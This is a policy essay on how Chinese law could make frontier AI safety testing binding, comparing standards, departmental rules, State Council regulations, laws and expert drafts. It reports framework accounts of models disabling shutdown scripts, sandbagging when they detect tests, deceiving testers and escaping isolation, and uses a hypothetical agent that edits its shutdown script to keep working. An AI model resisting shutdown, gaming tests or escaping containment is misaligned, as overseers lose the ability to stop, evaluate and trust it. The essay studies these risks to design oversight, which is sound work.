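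Developers of open models may have a further defence. 人民法院报's *以人为本智能向善* (2026) reports that courts may find people not liable if they provide code modules free and open source and have publicly explained the modules' functions and security risks. In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University defends this exemption on the grounds that the developer gives the software away and cannot control how others later use it.

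The exemption probably would not protect the developer of an untested model after a biological attack. It appears in the intellectual property section of the opinions, and model weights may not count as "code modules". The developer would also have to show that it had explained the security risks. If courts read that condition strictly, developers would have a reason to test their models before publishing them, but a developer could argue that it only had to disclose the risks it knew about. Fang Jianzhong (2026), in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”*, writes that both the standard for fault and the limits of the exemptions for open and closed models remain hard to apply.

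Lawsuits usually come after the harm, but Article 8 of the opinions explains how courts can issue injunctions to protect personality rights. The court's example is someone whose face appears in a fake sexual video. The Civil Code counts life and health among personality rights, so in theory a person could ask a judge to stop the release of a model that helps with pathogens. The applicant would need evidence that the developer was violating those rights or about to. A general fear that a stranger might misuse the model would almost certainly not be enough.

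Criminal law is unlikely to fill the gap. The opinions call for severe punishment of people who deliberately use AI to commit crimes, but also for judges to treat innovative conduct in AI research and development with caution. A developer that carelessly released a dangerous model could expect to benefit from that caution.

### Cases the public does not see

Officials often deal with companies privately, and many interviews and orders never become public. If an official summoned a developer over a hacking agent that was poorly isolated, and the developer fixed the problem, neither would have much reason to announce it.

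Officials also choose which cases to publicise. The *科技法治典型案例集*, a collection of 46 technology cases from Beijing, covers subjects including trade secrets, open-source software, digital likenesses and pricing algorithms. The compilers wanted instructive examples, so the mix of subjects is a poor guide to how often each kind of case occurs.

Other cases against AI companies may be public but not labelled as AI cases. If a regulator fined an AI company for leaking customer records, it would probably call the case a data breach. Dang (2026), in *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care*, reports that prosecutors charged 4,739 people in 2025 in cases related to data security breaches. That total does not show how many worked for AI companies.

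There are few known enforcement cases for an industry of this size. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) cites an official count of 10,740 companies working on large models, agents, robotics and related technology. Even if regulators had penalised a hundred of them, that would be less than 1%.

Widespread compliance could explain a low number of penalties for breaching duties that companies understand, such as labelling and filing, but it doesn't explain a lack of cases about dangerous capabilities well, because companies have hardly any specific duties in that area.

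Restraint is more plausible. In the annual report that Dang describes, Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court, told the legislature that courts had allowed a "margin for error" in technological innovation. Regulators may well share that attitude, especially towards companies that compete with American AI labs.

The lack of a clear legal duty is probably the main reason regulators have not taken enforcement action over dangerous capabilities such as help with pathogens. A hacking agent that escaped from a Chinese laboratory would better test whether regulators are choosing to hold back, because they could use several provisions of the Cybersecurity Law. If they knew about the escape and still did nothing, gaps in the law would not explain it.

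## How a binding frontier AI duty could be enacted

China could make safety tests for frontier models compulsory through a mandatory national standard, a departmental rule, a State Council regulation or a law. A departmental rule would probably be the quickest, but its penalties would be light. A State Council regulation looks like the best compromise, because it could cover models a company keeps in-house and let officials suspend the company's business. In 2026 officials announced plans for AI legislation and safety standards, but the Standing Committee had no general AI bill before it.

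### What Framework 3.0 recommends

TC260 published a new version of its AI safety framework on 14 September 2026. The framework describes loss of control far more directly than the laws and rules that bind developers, so it is a useful source of possible duties.

The framework is not binding. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 wrote it with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the CAC, to build consensus and improve people's ability to deal with risks. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) credits it to "the Chinese government", which makes it sound more like a regulation than it is. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, on the 2025 version, explains that the CAC had not rushed to issue new binding rules after those on generative AI, and was instead using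 TC260's yearly updates to keep its influence.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats loss of control partly as a present problem. To finish a task, a model may take system permissions without authorisation, deceive the people testing it, hide its abilities or refuse a user's orders. TC260 cites reports of models that disabled their shutdown script, and of others that deliberately did worse once they recognised a test. It also mentions models that broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to improve their scores.

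In the preface, TC260 writes that AI has begun to improve itself and speed up its own development, and that people should watch whether the technology will advance beyond what humans can foresee and control. TC260 also wants researchers to work on shared guidelines for catastrophic AI risks.

TC260 warns that attackers can now carry out complex cyberattacks by giving a model instructions in ordinary language, and might build cyberweapons that act by themselves and spread. In the 2025 version, on which this one is based, TC260 also warned about extremists who use AI to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern in that version about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. In the new version, TC260 adds that the abuse of open-source models is a concern because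 users can remove a model's safeguards and the developer can't send a fix to every copy.

Much of the rest of the framework covers other problems, such as illegal content, biased data and foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips. A lawmaker would have to pick out the parts worth enforcing.

One part of the framework, its system of checks, is specific enough to become a duty. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped write the framework, describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and do spot checks. Li also wants the tests to change as the technology does.

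### Official warnings about control and biology

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control". He also asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. Two months later, TC260 repeated that request almost word for word as one of the framework's principles. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi's speech and cites the official text. MIRI is an American institute that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it has a reason to highlight such statements.

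Xi's meaning is less clear. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* calls the speech Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, but doubts it proves that China's leaders worry about alignment the way AI safety researchers do. Xi was also talking about global governance, so his call for laws was not a promise of a Chinese statute.

Official concern about biology seems to be newer. In its late 2025 arms control white paper, China flagged the combination of AI and chemicals with both civilian and military uses, but did not address biological, nuclear or cyber misuse, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. By 10 September 2026, the newsletter had run a headline about the CAC flagging both loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology, according to Concordia AI's archive.

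The late-2025 newsletter also describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI might escape control but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon. The report predates the American test escapes of July 2026.

### The four routes

| Route | Who decides | Heaviest penalties | Time a comparable measure took |
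|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard | The State Council, or a body it authorises | None of its own; other laws supply them | AI labelling standard: about a year from public draft to taking effect |
| Departmental rule | The CAC, usually with ministries | A small fine, unless a higher norm provides more | 2023 generative AI measures: four months from public draft to taking effect |
| State Council regulation | The State Council | Large fines, suspension of business and loss of licences | Network data regulation: just over three years from public draft to taking effect |
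| Law | The NPC or its Standing Committee | All of these, and detention | Data Security Law: 14 months from first reading to taking effect |

These times leave out the work that officials did before anyone saw a draft, which can take years.

An example shows what the routes would change. Suppose a developer in Tianjin has trained an agent that can work on a company's software for days at a time. The developer's engineers order the agent to stop partway through each of 1,000 practice jobs. It obeys in all but three, where it edits the shutdown script and keeps working. At that rate, if customers order it to stop 20,000 times a day, it will refuse about 60 times a day.

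Under the system Li describes, the developer would run this test, an outside laboratory would verify the results, and officials would check some of them. Chinese law does not currently require any of these steps.

### A mandatory standard

The Standardization Law allows mandatory national standards that protect health, the safety of people and property, or national security. A shutdown test would qualify, as would a test of whether a model helps with pathogens. TC260 could write the text, but it couldn't make the standard mandatory by itself.

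The Cybersecurity Law would then give the standard legal force. Article 24 requires network products and services to meet the mandatory requirements of national standards, so the Tianjin developer could not lawfully sell an agent that failed to meet them. Article 11 covers more developers because it also applies to anyone who builds or runs a network, including for internal use. But Article 11 is limited to network security, and the law sets no fine for breaching it.

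Even under Article 24, the fines don't cover every breach, because Article 62 doesn't list failure to meet a mandatory standard among those it punishes.

The standard could still make those fines easier to impose, because it would define what counts as a defect. If it required an agent to obey every order to stop, the three refusals would be security defects that the developer knew about. The developer could then be fined under Article 62 for releasing the agent without fixing them. A developer that never ran the test would still be harder to punish.

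Regulators could also use the Standardization Law, which bans services that fail a mandatory standard but leaves most of the penalties to other statutes. One of these is the consumer protection law, which allows fines of up to ten times the illegal gains, and suspension of business in serious cases, when a service doesn't meet safety requirements. That would work reasonably well if an AI agent wrecked a customer's computers, but it's doubtful that the law could cover a model that helps a customer poison other people.

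This route could fail because of the test. If the standard printed the exact test, developers could train their models to pass it. A perfect score would be even less reassuring if models could recognise when they were being tested, which TC260 describes in its own framework. Keeping the questions secret would make it harder to train for the test and would avoid publishing a list of useful questions about pathogens. But a standard takes about a year to replace, which would make it hard to keep changing the tests as Li wants.

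China may also lack people to do the testing. CNR quotes Wang Zhiwei of the central cyberspace office's data and technology support centre as saying that regular professional testing of safety guardrails still needs to be built up.

A testing duty would also need to specify which models it covers. TC260's framework grades risk by the setting in which people use AI, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes five grades in the 2025 version, from low to extremely serious, and a national standard on grading AI applications that was then in preparation. Scale is a sensible measure for a shopping assistant, but it could badly understate the risk of a model that designs pathogens and has twenty users.

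A recommended standard would be easier to issue, and a binding norm could later require companies to follow it. Standards therefore probably work best as a supplement to one of the other routes. The rule or regulation would specify who must test and the consequences of not testing, and the standard would describe how to test.

### A departmental rule

The CAC could use a departmental rule to set out the steps that don't belong in a technical standard. The rule could require the Tianjin developer to file its results by a certain date, hire an outside laboratory and let inspectors repeat the test.

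The CAC already uses such rules for new kinds of harm. Its draft on AI companions, released on 27 December 2025 for comment until 25 January, required providers to warn users against excessive use and to step in when users showed signs of addiction, according to DLA Piper. These duties are neither content control nor network security. Conventus Law lists the final measures among the predecessors of a bill published in July 2026, so they were issued before the end of that month, about seven months at most after the draft.

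The Cybersecurity Law's network protection duties would give a shutdown test a fairly good legal basis, because an agent that does not stop on command can damage the network it runs on. A pathogen test would have little legal basis beyond Article 20.

A rule also could not formally require the developer to get permission before release, because that would be a licence, and the Administrative Licensing Law does not let ministries create licences. Ministries can require a filing. In practice the difference may be small, because providers of public chatbots already have to complete their filing before launch. Few would launch while the CAC was still asking questions, though a developer that did would have a better legal argument than the CAC.

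This route is more likely to fail because the penalty is weak than because of a legal challenge. The fine would ordinarily be at most 100,000 yuan, so compliance would depend on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the CAC. That is probably enough to make a large company with a popular app comply, but it might not be enough for a small laboratory that plans to publish its model's weights and has no service for the CAC to suspend.

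### A State Council regulation

A State Council regulation could apply to anyone who trains or runs a frontier model, whether or not the public uses it. The regulation could require a licence and let officials suspend a company that didn't comply. The Tianjin developer might then have to stop using the agent in its own offices until the agent met the licensing requirements.

The State Council, China's cabinet, issues regulations much more often than it sends bills to the legislature. Vice Justice Minister Wu Zeng said at a May 2026 press conference that it had made or revised regulations 165 times in the five years to 2025 and submitted 60 bills to the Standing Committee, 央视新闻 reported.

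The State Council may already be preparing a suitable regulation. Its 2026 plan, as summarized by MLex, includes regulations on classified protection, the system that ranks networks by the harm an attack on them would do. The fines for breaching Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law would apply to any obligation added to those regulations, so one clause could require operators to keep a tested way of stopping any powerful agent on their networks. That would make the shutdown recommendation an enforceable duty without amending a statute.

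For a pathogen test, the State Council would need a separate regulation, based on the Biosecurity Law or on its own constitutional powers.

The main danger is delay. The police ministry published draft classified protection regulations in June 2018, and eight years later they were still on the cabinet's agenda. The police have long run the classified protection system, the CAC coordinates cybersecurity, and the industry ministry is responsible for the companies, so each would want a say in an AI clause. A short regulation covering only frontier AI tests might pass sooner, particularly under the revised drafting procedure for urgent and narrow subjects.

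### A new or amended law

The Standing Committee can create any of these duties and penalties. It could also make it a crime to release a dangerous model without testing it. A law could settle questions that a ministry would struggle with, such as whether publishing weights counts as a release and whether companies can appeal the CAC's decisions.

Legislators could enact a binding frontier AI duty without passing a general AI law. They could add a testing duty for agents to the Cybersecurity Law, and another for models that help with pathogens to the Biosecurity Law. MLex reports that the State Council is also preparing to submit a bill on cybercrime, which might be a suitable place for a duty to stop models from helping hackers.

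Bills on other subjects can also carry AI duties. The CAC published a draft Anti-Cyberbullying Law on 29 July 2026. According to Conventus Law, the draft's duties on monitoring AI content and on recommendation algorithms go beyond its stated subject. These duties mostly concern content control, but a bill on another subject could also require a safety test.

Legislators added the AI article to the 2025 amendment of the Cybersecurity Law in a few weeks, after three years of work on the rest of the amendment, but the article imposed nothing on companies. A duty that required several months of testing from Alibaba or DeepSeek would meet much more resistance. The most likely failure is therefore that legislators put a testing duty in the bill and then weaken it to another programmatic clause. If the final text only directed the state to "strengthen the testing of AI agents", the Tianjin developer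 could release its agent without waiting for any tests.

### Where legislation stands

Both bodies released their annual legislative plans on 11 May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026). Both plans include AI, although Xinhua's short English summary doesn't mention it.

The Standing Committee's 2026 legislative plan lists AI in its last group of projects, those still in preparation. Under the plan, the bodies concerned are to speed up research and drafting, and the timing of any review will depend on circumstances.

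Items in that group can still progress quickly. The entry that covers AI also covers action against online violence, and the CAC published a draft Anti-Cyberbullying Law less than three months after the plan came out. But cyberbullying is a far narrower subject than AI, so legislators have less to argue about.

The State Council's plans have changed more. In 2023 and 2024 it planned to submit a draft AI law to the Standing Committee. In 2025 it replaced this with a vaguer promise to advance legislation on the healthy development of AI. MLex summarizes the 2026 plan as accelerating comprehensive AI legislation. This looks like a partial return to the earlier idea, although "comprehensive legislation" need not mean a single AI law.

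Wu's statement at the May press conference was a little more cautious than that summary. According to 央视新闻, Wu said the government will "speed up research on and advance" (加快研究推进) comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI. Wu put this under promoting innovation and making China strong in science and technology, next to legislation for the low-altitude economy (drones and similar aircraft). So the official case for the law is at least as much about industry as about safety. Wu also praised short laws on narrow subjects as a way to respond quickly.

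In November the national economic planning agency added a promise of safety standards. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press reports, says an official surnamed Wang described plans for standards covering the whole life of AI systems, with regular reviews to replace outdated provisions. The headline calls them "rules", but they may be voluntary, since AiSeek doesn't specify whether they would be mandatory. It also gives no date for them. Wang also promised laws on data, computing power and algorithms, which were already in the State Council's May plan.

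These standards could do more for safety than anything else officials announced in 2026 if they are mandatory and cover development as well as deployment. Developers will be free to ignore standards that are only recommended until a regulator makes compliance a condition of something the developers want.

### The expert draft laws

Three groups of Chinese scholars have published their own drafts of an AI law. None is an official bill or has legal effect, though English-language articles sometimes make them sound like bills.

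The drafts differ considerably in how they would regulate the most capable models. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* compares the two older drafts. The model law led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would create a dedicated AI regulator, set separate duties for foundation models and require a licence for high-risk AI activities. The draft by scholars at China University of Political Science and Law would control advanced AI more strictly than other AI and set out liability in more detail.

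Nanjing University's law school released the third draft on 9 April 2026. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes it as a brief "basic law" of principles, which more specific regulations would fill in.

| Draft | Main tool for advanced AI | What the Tianjin developer might face |
|---|---|---|
| Academy of Social Sciences | Licences for high-risk activities and special duties for foundation models | No release without a licence, if the agent counts as high-risk |
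| University of Political Science and Law | Risk assessment, human supervision and liability | A duty to assess and explain the three refusals |
| Nanjing University | Principles for later regulations | Nothing definite until those regulations exist |

A licence is the strongest tool, because a regulator can withhold it. The developer would have to satisfy officials before release, and nobody would need to prove a violation afterwards.

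The University of Political Science and Law draft contains a duty close to the recommendation in TC260's framework. In CSET's translation, Article 9 requires developers and providers to assess and explain the safety risks of their products and services, and to set up human supervision and audits "in accordance with law". Unlike the 2023 Interim Measures, it names developers as well as providers. Article 7, in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*, adds a duty to take the technical and management measures needed to keep AI safe and reliable.

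Neither article would be easy to enforce as drafted. A developer could write two pages about its agent's risks, mention that the agent "occasionally delays shutdown", and argue that it had assessed and explained those risks. Article 9 sets no test, pass mark or point at which the assessment is due. The draft is even weaker on misuse, because it only encourages developers to build in restrictions that prevent illegal use.

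Any of the drafts would need a workable threshold for frontier duties. "Foundation model" is too broad, because many foundation models are small and fairly harmless. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would be more accurate, but developers would have to test a model to find out whether the duties applied to it. The obvious solution is to require tests from everyone who trains a model with more than a certain amount of computing power, and outside verification or a licence only from those with worrying results. A small model trained specially on virology could fall below the computing threshold, so the law would also have to name a few dangerous fields in which models of any size must be tested.

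Work on the drafts continues. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* covered an updated expert draft in 2025, and Concordia AI again listed expert draft AI laws as a subject of its 15 October 2026 newsletter. Zhou Hui of the Academy of Social Sciences group wants the State Council to have the power to suspend extremely dangerous AI. That power would be valuable whichever draft officials borrowed from.

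### Narrow rules first or an early general law

In the July 2026 interview in China Daily, Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin make a reasonable case for starting with narrow rules. Industries use AI in very different ways and face very different risks, so a general law would tend to be vague. Court cases, local legislation and pilot programmes would show what works, and the national law could then build on them.

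Experience partly supports this. The drafters of the AI law that the State Council planned in 2023 would mostly have been thinking about chatbots, and would probably have written little about agents that work for days and edit their own shutdown scripts. If China had passed that law, the Standing Committee would already need to amend it.

The argument that industries differ is much weaker for frontier models. A health regulator can write good rules for a diagnostic tool because it knows what the tool is for. The Tianjin agent could be used by a bank, a hospital or a power company, and its tendency to ignore orders would be present in all of them. Before release it belongs to no industry, so if each regulator waits for the agent to reach its own sector, none of them will test it while the developer still has the only copy.

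The best reason for an early general law is that a dedicated regulator, as in the Academy of Social Sciences draft, would be responsible for a model from the start of training. (Zhi, who favours a different approach, works at the same academy.) Officials would also not have to stretch laws on networks, data and exports to cover dangers that the drafters never considered.

But a general law would also have to settle many other disputes. Zhi and Dai's priorities for the next three to five years include data ownership, the lawful use of training data and liability. Publishers, AI companies and ministries could fight over those subjects for years. If the duty to test for dangerous capabilities is in the same bill, it can't be enacted until those disputes are settled.

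A narrow rule could avoid both problems if lawmakers defined it by capability instead of by industry. It might require developers of frontier models to test for a few dangers, such as hacking, help with weapons and resistance to shutdown, and leave copyright and data ownership to later laws. Zhi and Dai don't propose this, but it fits their calls for clear safety "red lines" and for moving security assessment into higher-ranking legislation. Such a rule also resembles the short, narrow laws that Wu praised.

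The State Council would be the natural body to start with, because it can create both the duty and serious penalties. The Standing Committee could later put the duty into a general law. By then the regulator would have several years of test results and would know, for example, whether three refusals in a thousand is unusually bad or typical for developers.
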